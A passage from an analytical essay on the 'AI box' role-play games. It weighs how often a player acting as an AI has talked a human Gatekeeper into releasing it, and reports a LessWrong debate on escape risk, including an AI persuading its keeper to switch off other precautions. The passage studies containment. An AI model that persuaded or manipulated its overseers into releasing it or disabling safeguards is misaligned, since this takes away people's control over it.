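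Forty is more speculative, but Tuxedage would probably not have found it absurd. In September 2013 he told Alexei that many games had taken place and that an AI win was "definitely the exception rather than the norm". He was then counting only four wins, Yudkowsky's and his own. If "exception" means no more than one game in ten, he must have believed there had been at least 36 holds. But he gave no count, and may only have meant that he kept hearing about Gatekeepers who won.

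Some players also started games and never reported how they ended. One LessWrong commenter, for example, mentioned being in the middle of games with at least two Gatekeepers. Another offered to be Gatekeeper if the log could be public, and complained that every AI party had backed out. Games that never took place don't belong in the rate, but these withdrawals suggest that the AI parties who go through with a game are more committed than most.

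Releases can go unreported too. Tuxedage searched hard for a win by anyone other than Yudkowsky but missed the one by the player with the deleted account. People on the chat channel had told him there might be others. The reader who corrected him first put the chance of another unrecorded win before Tuxedage's own at 70%, then lowered it to about 50%. The July 2002 series may contain several such wins.

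Still, a release is more newsworthy on LessWrong than a hold, so the missing games are probably mostly holds. Even with the five extra releases in the last row of the table, the release rate is far below the one in the published results.

The intervals given earlier don't account for any of this. They reflect only chance variation in a small number of games, and would be just as narrow if players had hidden a hundred games in which the gatekeeper kept the AI in the box.

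### Whether, how often and why

People who argue about the game often confuse three claims: that a person can talk a Gatekeeper into releasing the AI, that this happens often, and that some condition makes it more likely. Each claim needs a different kind of evidence, so a result may help to assess one but not another.

One well-documented case is enough to show that a release can happen. Tarwedge's game has a log, and Shulman, SoundLogic and Datawitch have all described their own defeats. Reports from Gatekeepers who won easily, however many there are, contradict only the claim that a release usually happens.

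Nobody knows how many games people have played, so nobody can say how often the AI party gets out. Perhaps the most reasonable reading is that a practised AI party who prepares has got out about half the time, and that the average volunteer does much worse. The estimate for practised players is based mainly on two men's results.

Showing what caused a result would take two games that differ in only one respect, and no two games in the table come close to that. The nearest are probably Tuxedage's games with SoundLogic and the first anonymous Gatekeeper, which he played under the same rules in the same month. The stake was more than ten times larger in the game he lost. But the opponent in that game had also read about Tuxedage's methods and set out to deceive him. The opponent believed that this reading had kept him from losing, and didn't mention the money as a reason.

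Two LessWrong commenters disagreed about how much the escape rate matters. One, apparently Shulman, had let the AI out himself. He argued that Yudkowsky's losses showed that Yudkowsky's powers of persuasion were not superhuman. The other answered that getting out less than half the time was still disastrous for security, even if it was unimpressive. If an AI has even a 1% chance of talking its way out, no other precaution can make the box more than 99% safe, because the AI can persuade its keeper to switch the other precautions off.

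The risk also grows with repetition. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an AI that tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting out at least once. On this view, the difference between a true release rate of 50% and one of 5% hardly matters, since both are far too high.

Shulman, if it was him, replied that the total risk also depends on how often the AI tries. A prisoner who faces execution for a failed escape will not usually gamble on a 1% chance, and designers might build an AI that would not either. The other commenter pointed out that people do escape from North Korean prison camps at roughly those odds, because staying is worse. The reply was to try to make staying in the box fairly good. The games cannot test that suggestion, because the AI party wins only by getting out and has no reason to accept a comfortable box.
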